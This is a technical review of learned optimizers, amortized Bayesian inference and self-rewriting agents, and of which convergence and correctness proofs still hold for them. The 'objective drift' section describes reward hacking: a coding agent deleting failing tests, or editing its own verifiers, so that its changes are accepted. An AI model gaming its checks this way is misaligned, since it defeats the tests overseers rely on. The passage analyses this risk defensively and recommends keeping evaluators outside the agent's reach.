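# Risks when learning systems replace their own inference or optimization algorithms

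## What is replaced when a system learns its own algorithm

A machine learning system fits itself to data by running an algorithm that people have usually written by hand. Examples include gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, and Markov chain Monte Carlo, which statisticians use to work out what data imply about an unknown quantity. Mathematicians have analysed both for decades and can state conditions under which each one works. Some newer systems replace part of the hand-written algorithm with something learned or searched for: a neural network that computes weight updates, a network that outputs the statistical answer directly, a learning rule found by automated search, or a program that edits its own source code. Theorems proved for the hand-written algorithm do not automatically apply to the new one.

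The idea predates deep learning. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed evolving learning procedures along with the solutions they find. In 1991, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues added parameters to the rule a network uses to adjust its connections, so that the rule could also be optimized.

### Optimization and inference

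Training a model means choosing its parameters $\theta$ (in a neural network, the weights) so that a loss function, averaged over a set of training examples, comes out small. Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, builds a whole course on this formulation. Gradient descent does it by repeating one step:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size. Adam, the classic choice for large networks, adds a memory. Writing $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$, it keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides one by the root of the other:

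$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

The hats mark averages corrected for starting at zero, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. A weight moves by nearly the full step when its gradients keep the same sign, and hardly moves when they keep changing sign. A person chose this formula, but many other functions of the same inputs would also give an update.

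An inference algorithm answers a different question: given the data, which values of an unknown quantity are plausible, and how plausible? In the Bayesian version the user supplies a prior $\pi_0(\theta)$, which encodes what was plausible before the data, and a likelihood $\ell(\theta,y)$, which measures how well each value of $\theta$ accounts for the observation $y$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

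$$\pi(\theta\mid y) = \frac{\ell(\theta,y)\,\pi_0(\theta)}{Z(y)}, \qquad Z(y)=\int \ell(\theta,y)\,\pi_0(\theta)\,d\theta$$

The trouble is $Z(y)$, an integral over every possible $\theta$, which is out of reach for most models with more than a few parameters. Gimperlein and Oberguggenberger (2026), in *A pedestrian's approach to Bayesian methods for inverse problems*, explain the usual way around it, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. In its simplest form the algorithm stands at some value $\theta$, proposes a random nearby value $\theta'$, and moves there with probability

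$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\ell(\theta',y)\,\pi_0(\theta')}{\ell(\theta,y)\,\pi_0(\theta)}\right)$$

Otherwise the chain stays where it is. $Z$ cancels out of the ratio. Suppose a coin has landed heads 7 times in 10, and every bias was equally plausible beforehand. A chain at a bias of 0.5 always accepts a move to 0.7, which explains the data better. A chain at 0.7 accepts the move back about 44 per cent of the time. Over a long run, the share of time the chain spends in any region approaches that region's posterior probability. The method is slow, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) points out that the user must start again for every new dataset.

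### The inner loop and the outer loop

Systems that learn an algorithm run two nested processes. The inner loop uses an algorithm to learn or infer on one task, and the outer loop trains, searches for or selects that algorithm. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the inner loop works through the examples of one task, while the outer loop works through a set of tasks. In the mildest case, the outer loop only tunes settings such as the step size. In the cases that matter here, it produces the algorithm itself. When it does so by training on many tasks, researchers call the process meta-training.

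For optimizers, *L-SR1* (2025) gives the general form:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \varphi_\Theta(\nabla f(x_k), x_k, \ldots), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f(x_k)$$

A learned optimizer replaces gradient descent's update, $-\eta\nabla f$, with a function $\varphi_\Theta$, whose parameters $\Theta$ are separate from the parameters $x$ of the model being trained. During meta-training, an outer loop runs $K$ inner steps, adds up the task's loss $f$ after each step, and adjusts $\Theta$ to reduce that sum. The outer loop usually makes this adjustment with a hand-written algorithm, often Adam. *Enhancing Fractional Gradient Descent with Learned Optimizers* (2025) explains that once meta-training ends, $\Theta$ stays fixed and only $x$ changes. The optimizer therefore does not keep learning how to optimize while in use.

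### Four kinds of replacement

**Learned optimizers** replace the update formula. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, put a small neural network where Adam's formula would stand. For each weight the network receives features computed from the gradient and from running statistics, and outputs a proposed change $\Delta p_t$. Hand-written steps then rescale that change to a standard size and apply it:

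$$p_{t+1} = p_t - \eta\,\Delta p_t - \eta\alpha\,p_t$$

The last term, weight decay, pulls weights toward zero. The user still picks the step size $\eta$, whereas VeLO, an earlier and far more compute-intensive learned optimizer, tunes its own. The designers choose the loss that the optimizer must reduce, the four small image-classification tasks used in meta-training, and the score that the outer loop improves. They also replace the algorithm themselves, through training, and the optimizer does not modify itself while in use.

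**Amortized inference** replaces the sampler. A network trains once on simulated data and afterwards returns an approximate posterior for any new dataset in a single pass. The name comes from accounting: *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the one-off cost of training spreads over all later analyses. One family of methods, neural posterior estimation, has the network output a distribution over the unknown parameters. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, skip the parameters and go straight to predictions. They draw an artificial dataset from a prior, hide some of its labels, and train a transformer (the architecture behind large language models) to predict the hidden labels from the rest, with the loss

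$$\ell_\theta = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_\theta(y\mid x, D)\right]$$

where $D$ is the visible part of the dataset and $q_\theta$ the network's predicted distribution. They call the result a prior-data fitted network.

TabPFN, a network of this type for spreadsheets, shows how much the designers still decide. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that builds a random causal graph, passes noise through it using small neural networks and decision trees, and takes some nodes as columns and one as the label to predict. The network was trained on about 100 million such datasets. The user then gives the trained network a real table with only some rows labelled, and the network fills in the missing labels without changing its weights. This is in-context learning, which researchers first observed in large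 language models. Later versions include *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). The designers set the prior by writing the generator, and neither the prior nor the weights change in use, but there is no longer a visible procedure with steps that someone could inspect.

**Discovered learning rules** come mostly from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and updates its behaviour. Researchers had spent years developing the update rules by hand (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*). For DiscoRL, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025, *disco rl*) had a "meta-network" define the loss that each agent minimizes, and adjusted that network according to how well a large population of agents then performed. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several options, including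 evolving the rule and having a language model propose it as code. Designers still choose the rewards, the environments and the outer measure of performance, and they again do the replacing. But the replacement goes deeper than in a learned optimizer such as Celo2, because DiscoRL changes the loss itself rather than how a model descends a given loss.

**Agents that rewrite their own code** are the only kind in which the system itself does the replacing. The theoretical model is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) drops the proof and tests each rewrite on coding benchmarks instead. A language model with code around it (the harness, or scaffold) reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and edits the harness to add it. The system does not change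 the language model's weights or the procedure that stores old versions and picks which one to modify next.

Ren and colleagues describe an agent as a pair $(\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$ of model weights and scaffold. They count a change as self-improvement when the agent's own activity produces the signal for it and the change lasts beyond the task. By this definition, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself, though only in its scaffold, while Celo2, TabPFN and DiscoRL do not.

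Self-improving systems differ in how much of their own machinery they change. AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve programs, keeps its own search procedure fixed, according to *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026). *Do Self-Improving Vision-Language Agents Really Learn to See?* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the improvement procedure can also be edited. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) reserves the strict sense of "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also change their reward code, their task generators and the verifiers that accept or reject changes.

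### What people mean by a guarantee

A guarantee is a proved statement about an algorithm's behaviour, together with the conditions under which it holds. The word covers at least five different statements, and an algorithm can satisfy one while failing the others.

*Convergence* concerns whether an optimizer eventually settles. Suppose the gradient never changes by more than $M$ times the distance moved, and the step size $\eta$ is at most $1/M$. Then each step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at least $\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2$. If the loss is bounded below, the gradients must shrink to zero, though the loss may not reach its minimum. This argument requires each step to follow the negative gradient, which is not guaranteed when a neural network outputs the step, unless the network is designed to ensure it.

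*Correctness of the sampled distribution* is the corresponding claim for samplers, and it has two parts that people often confuse. The first is that Metropolis-Hastings leaves the posterior unchanged, so samples that follow it continue to do so. The second is that a chain reaches the posterior from an arbitrary start, which *Energy-based models for inverse imaging problems* (2025) stresses requires a further condition on the proposals. Even the full theorem concerns only the posterior under the user's model. Gimperlein and Oberguggenberger split the error of an estimate into sampling error, which shrinks as the number of independent draws grows, and systematic error from a wrong likelihood or physical model, which nothing controls.

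*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so events that a model gives an 80 per cent probability happen about 80 per cent of the time. Müller and colleagues list this as an advantage of Bayesian prediction, which is valid when the prior fits. But calibration is an average over many cases. A forecaster who gives the yearly frequency of rain every morning is calibrated but of little use. Similarly, a network can be calibrated across its training datasets without giving the right posterior for the dataset at hand.

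*Generalization* concerns performance on data not used in training. Ordinarily, it means that the gap between a model's average loss on its training set and its expected loss on fresh data from the same source is bounded. Learned algorithms also raise the question of meta-generalization, which is how well they perform on tasks unlike those in meta-training. Convergence doesn't guarantee either kind, because an optimizer can drive the training loss to zero and still produce a model that fails on everything new.

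The last guarantee is *pursuit of the intended objective*, the claim that the system optimizes what its designers wanted. The other guarantees hold relative to a given loss or prior. To prove this one, somebody would have to formally specify what the designers want, and in most applications nobody has done this.

### Three routes of objective drift

Objective drift is a growing difference between what the designers wanted and what the replacement algorithm optimizes or is selected for. It can happen in three ways.

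One is a *poor meta-training objective*. The outer loop improves a score that only approximates what the user wants. Moudgil and colleagues score their optimizer by its average loss over runs of 100 to 2,000 steps, which rewards early progress. VeLO's training used the loss at the end of the run, which ignores how quickly the loss fell along the way. A user may instead want a good model at the end of a run many times longer. The outer loop could work correctly and still favor an optimizer that sacrifices later gains for quick ones, because that optimizer could do very well on a short-run average.

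A second route is an *acquired objective*. The outer loop selects for results, and different internal procedures can produce the same results on the training tasks. Suppose every maze used in meta-training has a green door at the exit. An algorithm that seeks exits and one that seeks green doors earn identical scores, and their behavior differs only in a maze where the green door is somewhere else. This route requires the learned algorithm itself to steer toward a target, which not every learned algorithm does. Discovered rules are hard to check for an acquired objective. DiscoRL's agents, for example, make predictions to which the designers assigned no meaning in advance, so inspecting an equation does not reveal what those predictions are for.

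The remaining route is *exploitation of the evaluator*, also called reward hacking. A coding agent whose edits are kept if the tests pass can repair the program, or it can delete the failing test. Deleting the test raises the score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. The agent has more opportunities for this when it can edit more of the system, and the most when it can edit the verifiers. Rewrites are also usually accepted on weak evidence. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* finds that existing methods rely either on the model's own judgment or on a gain in one aggregate number.

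Repeated self-modification can make any of these problems worse. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks omit properties such as safety and robustness, a self-improvement loop could amplify the misalignment from one generation to the next. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends held-out tests, separate versions and the ability to roll back. The right fix depends on how the problem arises. A better scoring measure fixes a poor meta-training objective but doesn't help with an acquired objective that already scores perfectly. In that case, designers need more varied tasks or a way to inspect the algorithm. If an agent could exploit its evaluator, the evaluator has to be kept where the agent cannot modify it.

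### What proofs, experiments and field reports can establish

A proof covers only the cases that meet its conditions, but it covers all of them, including those nobody has tried. With learned components, often nobody can verify that a particular trained network meets those conditions. A safeguard can address this by checking the learned algorithm's output and switching to a trusted algorithm if the check fails. The proof then has to cover the check and the fallback, but not how the network works.

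Experiments can show an effect and, with a suitable comparison, its cause. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of their system in which the agent doing the editing never changes, so a difference between that version and the full system points to self-modification as the cause. The finding is still limited to the tasks, model sizes and run lengths tested. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) add that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement. They compare studies by whether they test independently, control for resources, check transfer to other settings and run for several rounds.

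Reports from real use can show that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, on data that researchers did not choose. They seldom give a rate, because few people count the runs in which nothing unusual happens, and they seldom isolate a cause, because several things usually change at once. An absence of reports is weak evidence of safety, and it is weakest for learned inference, where a wrong posterior can look as plausible as a right one and the user may never discover the error.

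## Proofs about learned optimizers

### Where the classical proof breaks

The convergence proof for gradient descent is short enough to follow line by line. Take a loss $L$ that is bounded below and smooth, the usual name for having the limit $M$ on how fast its gradient can change. For such a loss, every possible step $u$ satisfies

$$L(\theta+u) \le L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta)^\top u + \frac{M}{2}\|u\|^2$$

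The middle term is the change that the slope at $\theta$ predicts, and the last term limits how far curvature can spoil the prediction. Gradient descent takes $u=-\eta\nabla L(\theta_t)$, which gives

$$L(\theta_{t+1}) \le L(\theta_t) - \eta\left(1-\frac{M\eta}{2}\right)\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2$$

The bracket is positive whenever $0<\eta<2/M$, so each step lowers the loss unless the gradient is already zero. (The stricter condition $\eta\le 1/M$ keeps the bracket at one half or more.) Adding up these inequalities over all steps cancels the intermediate losses and leaves

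$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2 \le \frac{L(\theta_0)-\inf L}{\eta(1-M\eta/2)}$$

The right-hand side is finite, so the gradients must shrink to zero.

When a network chooses $u$, the first inequality still holds because it depends only on the loss, but the second is no longer guaranteed. The network's output may not point downhill, so the middle term can be positive. Even if the direction is good, the output can be so long that the last term outweighs the decrease. Without a guaranteed decrease at each step, the argument that sums these decreases no longer works.

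Observing that a learned optimizer reduces the loss during meta-training does not prove that it converges. Sucker and Ochs (2024), in *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize*, point out that designers see each training problem only along the path the optimizer took, and only for as many steps as they ran it. A proof by induction needs a statement about every step, and a limit involves steps that nobody has run.

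### The noisy quadratic model

Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, studied a case simple enough to solve exactly. The loss is a bowl whose centre $\xi_t$ jumps at random around zero, which imitates the noise of training on small random batches of data. A matrix $H$ gives the bowl's curvature. The optimizer adds two terms: an ordinary gradient step of size $\alpha$, which stays fixed, and a learned matrix $P$ applied to the same gradient. Substituting the gradient $H(\theta_t-\xi_t)$ into the update gives

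$$\theta_{t+1} = A\theta_t + (I-A)\xi_t, \qquad A = I-(\alpha I+P)H$$

The best value of $\theta$ is zero, so $\theta_t$ is the error. Each step multiplies the error by $A$ and adds noise. The old error decays to zero if the spectral radius of $A$, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. If the radius is above 1, the average loss grows without limit as the run gets longer.

In one dimension these matrices are single numbers. Suppose $\alpha=0.05$, meta-training produced $P=0.1$, and no training task had a curvature above 10. At curvature 10 the multiplier is $1-0.15\times10=-0.5$, so the error changes sign and halves at each step, and after 20 steps about a millionth of it remains. If a user then applies the same optimizer to a task with curvature 15, the multiplier becomes $1-0.15\times15=-1.25$, and after 20 steps the error is about 87 times its starting size. Each step still points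 downhill but overshoots the minimum by more than the last.

Harrison and colleagues prove the general condition, for a symmetric positive definite $H$ and a diagonalizable $P$ with real eigenvalues. The spectral radius is at most 1 if

$$-\alpha \le \lambda_{\min}(P) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_{\max}(P)\le \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}(H)}-\alpha$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. In the example, the second inequality puts the limit at a curvature of $2/0.15$, or about 13.3. The first concerns learned rules that go uphill. With $P=-0.1$ the two terms sum to $-0.05$, and the error grows at any curvature. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.12 makes the sum positive and rescues the optimizer. But the same $\alpha$ next to the original $P=0.1$ gives a multiplier of $-1.2$ at curvature 10, so a task that used to work now diverges. A trusted term protects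 against uphill steps and leaves less room before overshooting.

Dividing the update by the square root of the curvature, which Adam does approximately, loosens the second condition when curvature is high. In the example, this raises the limit from 13.3 to about 178.

A stable optimizer does not necessarily settle at the minimum. Because the noise never stops, even the stable optimizer at curvature 10 keeps jittering around the minimum, with three times the variance of the noise. Harrison and colleagues call stability a proxy for convergence and leave open how far neural network training resembles a convex problem. They also note that neural network training, unlike the quadratic model, tends to run up against the upper limit, so the example's curvature of 15 is not unusual.

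STAR, an optimizer designed using this analysis, combines a trusted term, a penalty on large network weights and a rescaled output. It stayed stable for almost a hundred times as many steps as were used in meta-training, while the plain network it was built from diverged. No theorem covers STAR, though, because a network's output is not a fixed matrix times the gradient. More meta-training does not guarantee generalization either. Moudgil and colleagues report that VeLO, despite the large amount of compute used to meta-train it, failed to generalize beyond tasks of 600 million parameters.

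### Switching to a trusted optimizer

One way to get a theorem back is to add a safeguard. Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, write the trusted algorithm as a map $T$ from one point to the next, for instance a single gradient step. Their test uses the distance $\|y-T(y)\|$ that the trusted algorithm would move if it started from $y$. This distance, the residual, is zero exactly at a solution. The safeguarded optimizer starts with a reference value $\mu$ equal to the residual at the starting point, and then repeats four steps:

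1. Compute the network's proposal $y$.
2. Compute the residual $\|y-T(y)\|$.
3. If the residual is at most $c\mu$, for a fixed $c$ below 1, move to $y$. Otherwise take the trusted step $T(\theta_t)$.
4. If the residual at the new point is at most $c\mu$, update $\mu$ by a fixed rule, such as replacing it with that residual.

The proof splits into two cases. If the network passes the test infinitely often, $\mu$ falls to zero, which forces the residuals to zero, and the trusted steps in between never increase the distance to a solution. If the network passes only finitely often, the run eventually uses only classical steps, and the old theorem applies. In both cases the distance to the set of solutions goes to zero, however bad the network is.

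The theorem requires a convex problem that has a solution, a well-behaved trusted map (gradient descent qualifies for any step size below $2/M$), and residuals that grow without bound far from the solutions, which a small quadratic penalty on the weights can ensure. The designer has to choose how closely $\mu$ follows recent progress. Good learned optimizers sometimes get worse for a few steps on the way to a better result, which a strict reference value prevents, but a loose one permits long oscillations. Sucker and Ochs object that constraints of this sort reduce performance towards that of hand-made algorithms. Heaton and colleagues' results are more encouraging: in one test on data from an unfamiliar distribution, the safeguard activated only at iterations 2, 7 and 12.

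Computing the residual takes an extra gradient at every step and can't begin until the proposal is known. *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers* (Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl, 2022) replaces the test with one that takes less computation. The guard computes the learned proposal $y$ and an ordinary gradient step $z$ from the same point, compares their losses, and keeps $y$ only if its loss is lower. In the curvature-15 example, starting from an error of 1 and a loss of 7.5, the learned step would raise the loss to about 11.7. A gradient step of size 0.1 would lower it to about 1.9, so the guard takes the gradient step.

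With this test, the new loss is never higher than the loss after a gradient step. This restores the guaranteed decrease that the classical proof needs, and the decreases can be summed as before. The published theorem states that the optimizer reaches the single minimum if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upward at least as steeply as some fixed parabola). For non-convex losses, Vítků and colleagues claim convergence to a local minimum, but the descent argument alone shows only that the gradient vanishes, which also happens at a saddle point.

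The theorem assumes an exact comparison of losses, but in practice nobody computes the full loss of a neural network at every step. Vítků and colleagues instead ran each optimizer for 10 steps and then compared them on 10 fresh batches of data. They needed several steps because their learned optimizer began by exploring, and raised the loss considerably before lowering it. On one unfamiliar dataset, the guarded optimizer started to diverge after 20,000 steps. They suspect that the loss was by then so low that noise between batches exceeded the difference between the two proposals, so the guard kept picking the wrong one.

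*Safeguarded Learning-Assisted Nonlinear Conjugate Gradient Methods* (2026) presents a newer design with a smaller role for the network, whose correction changes only the first step length that a fallback search tries. The search accepts a step only after verifying the Armijo condition, which requires the loss to fall by at least a set fraction of what the slope predicts. A bad network can therefore waste computation, but it cannot make the search accept a step that fails this condition. The software also has an optional emergency branch for when the search fails, but the convergence theorem does not cover it. Anyone relying on the guarantee would have to switch the branch off or record when it runs.

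### Building convergence into the update

A designer can also restrict the network to outputs that cannot break convergence. Martin and Furieri (2024), in *Learning to optimize with convergence guarantees using nonlinear system theory*, do this for smooth losses that need not be convex. Their update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\nabla L(\theta_t) + v_t, \qquad 0<\eta<\frac1M, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^\infty \|v_t\|^2<\infty$$

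The learned part $v_t$ may point anywhere, uphill included, but its squared lengths must have a finite sum. The classical proof then goes through with one extra term. For $\eta=1/(2M)$, their inequality can be written as

$$\sum_{t}\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2 \le 8M\left(L(\theta_0)-\inf L\right) + 24M^2\sum_{t}\|v_t\|^2$$

The right-hand side is still finite, so the gradients vanish. To enforce the condition, one network computes the direction of $v_t$ from gradients and losses. A second network computes its length, and that network's architecture guarantees a finite sum for any weights. Meta-training therefore needs no constraints, and even an optimizer whose training was interrupted converges.

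Martin and Furieri also prove the converse. Any algorithm whose updates and gradients both have finite sums of squares can be written in this form, by defining $v_t$ as the algorithm's update plus $\eta\nabla L(\theta_t)$. So the restriction excludes no algorithm that converges in this sense. But it still lets the learned part move the weights any distance, because lengths of $1/(t+1)$ have a finite sum of squares but an infinite sum. Every finite run also satisfies the condition, so an optimizer could behave terribly for a million steps and still belong to the family, provided that it settles down afterwards. The inequality above is more informative than the limit alone, but only for someone who knows $M$ and the actual sum of the $v_t$ terms.

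In their experiment, a small classifier of handwritten digits reached 87 per cent accuracy after 20 steps with the constrained learned optimizer, against about 72 per cent with Adam. An unconstrained network reached similar accuracy, but its updates never faded and the classifier's weights diverged. The constrained optimizer did not generalize to a different dataset, Fashion-MNIST. An optimizer guaranteed to converge on every smooth loss may still be useful on very few of them.

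*Learning to Optimize with Guarantees* (Martin, Manchester and Furieri, 2025) proves a stronger result for narrower classes of problems. It starts from a trusted algorithm that converges linearly, meaning its distance to the solutions shrinks at least as fast as $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma<1$, up to a polynomial factor. If that distance shrinks at every step, the designer can add a learned term at every step and keep the same exponential rate, as long as the term also decays like $\gamma^t$ up to a polynomial factor. Again, the converse holds, except in unusual cases such as algorithms that keep jumping between solutions. The gradient descent version of the result covers some non-convex losses, but not smooth losses in general. Nesterov's accelerated method, a variant of gradient descent with momentum, doesn't shrink the distance at every step, so the learned term can be added only every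 $N$ steps, and the proved rate gets slightly worse. A smaller $N$ gives the network more influence but worsens the proved rate further.

They tested this on nearly degenerate systems of linear equations, training on 1,024 systems for 10,000 steps each and testing on 256 others. The learned optimizer first moved along the positive gradient, which increased the loss but built up momentum that it then used to overtake Nesterov's method. A human designer would be unlikely to try that, and a guard that compared losses after every step would have blocked it. When they removed the decay condition, meta-training became so unstable that they had to cut the runs to 30 steps, and the resulting optimizers could diverge when run for longer, even on problems from the training distribution.

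Under the decay condition, the learned part fades, so it speeds up the early phase but the long-run rate remains that of the trusted algorithm. The designer must also know enough about the problem class to compute $\gamma$, and for hard problems $\gamma$ can be so close to 1 that the guarantee is weak in practice. The test systems had a condition number (the ratio of largest to smallest curvature) of about 117 million. By the formula Martin and colleagues give for Nesterov's method, a problem class that badly conditioned has $\gamma\approx0.99995$, and $\gamma^t$ falls only to about 0.63 over 10,000 steps.

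Other designs keep the learned part simpler. *Greedy Learning to Optimize with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) uses update rules that are linear in their parameters, such as a separate step size for each weight or a full matrix multiplying the gradient. These rules have worst-case convergence rates, and if the training problems are convex, finding the best parameters is also a convex problem. However, the rule can't be a neural network. *A Trainable Optimizer* (2025) trains the optimizer and the model at the same time, and proves convergence for both the model's weights and the error in the learned approximation of the gradient. Those proofs rely on the approximation being linear.

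### Bounds over a distribution of tasks

Both of the preceding approaches aim at every problem in a class. A statistical bound gives that up, and asks how often the optimizer will succeed on new problems drawn from the same source as the training problems. Sucker and Ochs (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the main tool, PAC-Bayes theory, to this field. It treats the optimizer's parameters as random. The designer fixes a distribution $Q_0$ over them before seeing any training problems, and meta-training produces another distribution, $Q$. With $N$ independent training problems, the following bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

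$$p \le g\left(\hat p + \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)+\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad g(x)=\frac{1-e^{-\lambda x/N}}{1-e^{-\lambda/N}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the failure rate on the training problems and $p$ is the failure rate on new ones, both averaged over $Q$. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far training moved the distribution, and $\lambda$ is a constant that the designer sets beforehand. If an optimizer fails on 5 per cent of 1,000 training problems, the divergence is 3, $\delta=0.05$ and $\lambda=500$, then the failure rate on new problems is at most about 7.8 per cent. The calculation does not use the network's internal workings.

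"Failure" has to be something a designer can observe. Convergence isn't observable, because no finite part of a run determines whether the rest converges. Sucker and Ochs (2024) instead use three conditions that, for a broad class of losses, together imply convergence to a critical point, where the gradient is zero. Every step must lower the loss by at least a fixed multiple of the step's squared length, the gradient's norm after each step must be at most a fixed multiple of the step's length, and the weights must stay bounded. Their theorem bounds the probability that a new run satisfies all three.

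The bound guaranteed convergence on about 75 per cent of new problems for a learned optimizer on quadratic problems with 200 variables, and on about 92 per cent for one that trained small neural networks of 351 weights. In the quadratic case, the true rate was well above the guarantee because the conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary. For example, the optimizer that Martin and colleagues found, which raises the objective before lowering it, would fail these conditions although it provably converges.

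These percentages are somewhat doubtful as guarantees of convergence in the strict sense, because the runs lasted at most 500 steps. In a finite run where the optimizer keeps moving, some multiple is always large enough to satisfy the second condition, as Sucker and Ochs acknowledge for their quadratic experiment. The weights are also trivially bounded unless they overflow, so the runs test only the first condition. Sucker and Ochs list the finite run as the most important of four drawbacks. They also report that training an optimizer to satisfy the conditions is slow and difficult, and that requiring a drop at every step is poorly suited to training on random batches.

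*A Probabilistic Framework for Learnable Optimization Algorithms* (Ochs and Sucker, 2024) extends the approach to other bounded measures of a run, including the time until the optimizer meets a stopping criterion. *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (Sucker, Fadili and Ochs, 2024) lets the designer accept a lower probability of convergence in exchange for greater speed. However, a bound on the loss over a short run certifies only short-run performance, so an optimizer biased towards quick gains can still satisfy it.

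PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the assumption that future problems come from the training distribution. In the curvature example, even an excellent bound computed from tasks with curvature up to 10 would guarantee nothing at 15. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) similarly criticizes the field as a whole, arguing that structural constraints limit what the optimizer can learn, while methods based on distributions either bring back worst-case caution or certify something other than what the user deploys. The last criticism can also be made of PAC-Bayes bounds, since they concern an average over $Q$ and most users will run a single network.

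Combining the methods helps to some extent. Martin and colleagues observe that their construction prevents runs from diverging, which keeps the loss on each run bounded, as a standard PAC-Bayes bound requires. An optimizer could then have both a worst-case rate on the whole problem class and a statistical bound on its average performance. However, their experiments use a single deterministic network rather than a random one, and they report no statistical bound for it.

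### Which solution the optimizer reaches

All of these theorems guarantee convergence to a minimum of the training loss, or only to a point where its gradient is zero. A strongly convex loss has only one such point, so convergence determines the final model. A neural network's loss usually has many, and the models at those points can behave differently.

A model with two weights illustrates the problem. It predicts $w_1a+w_2b$ from inputs $a$ and $b$, and its only training example is $a=b=1$ with the answer 1, so every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits perfectly. Gradient descent from $(0,0)$ moves both weights equally and ends at $(0.5,\,0.5)$. A learned optimizer that takes the same gradient steps but also adds $(99.5,\,-99.5)$ to the weights, only at the first step, ends at $(100,\,-99)$. This optimizer belongs to Martin and Furieri's convergent family because the added term has a finite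 squared length. Both models have zero training loss, but on the new input $a=1$, $b=0$, the first predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 100.

The other two methods would not catch this either. A loss guard would accept a direct jump to $(100,\,-99)$, because the loss there is zero, which is lower than the loss after one ordinary gradient step. The same jump satisfies all three of Sucker and Ochs's conditions, so it would count as a success under their bound. To exclude it, a designer would have to add a preference between the two solutions to the loss, such as a penalty on large weights, or score the learned optimizer on data the model did not train on. Scoring on such data changes what meta-training selects for, but it does not strengthen the convergence theorems.

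## Proofs about learned inference

### What a sampler guarantees for one dataset

Markov chain Monte Carlo works on one dataset at a time, and its guarantee concerns that dataset alone. Fix the data $y$ and run Metropolis-Hastings to produce values $\theta_1, \theta_2, \ldots$ If the chain can get from any starting point to every region that has posterior probability, then for any quantity $f$ with a finite posterior average,

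$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\theta_t)\ \longrightarrow\ \int f(\theta)\,\pi(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta \qquad (T\to\infty)$$

The theorem applies even to a dataset unlike any analysed before, but it does not specify how large $T$ must be. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sampler that mixes and converges returns the posterior of the user's model even when that model describes reality badly.

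### A guarantee on average over the simulator

Neural posterior estimation has a different kind of guarantee. The designer draws $\theta$ from the prior, simulates a dataset $y$ from it, and repeats this many times. The network's output $q(\theta\mid y)$ is then trained to minimize

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_0,\ y\sim\ell(\theta,\cdot)}\left[-\log q(\theta\mid y)\right]$$

The normalizing constant $Z(y)$, which Metropolis-Hastings avoids computing, is also the probability density with which the simulator produces $y$. Grouping the simulated pairs by dataset therefore gives

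$$J(q) = \int Z(y)\left[H(y) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid y)\big)\right]dy$$

Here $H(y)$ is the entropy of the true posterior, which does not depend on the network. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the loss is smallest when $q$ equals the true posterior. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for prior-data fitted networks, which predict labels instead of parameters.

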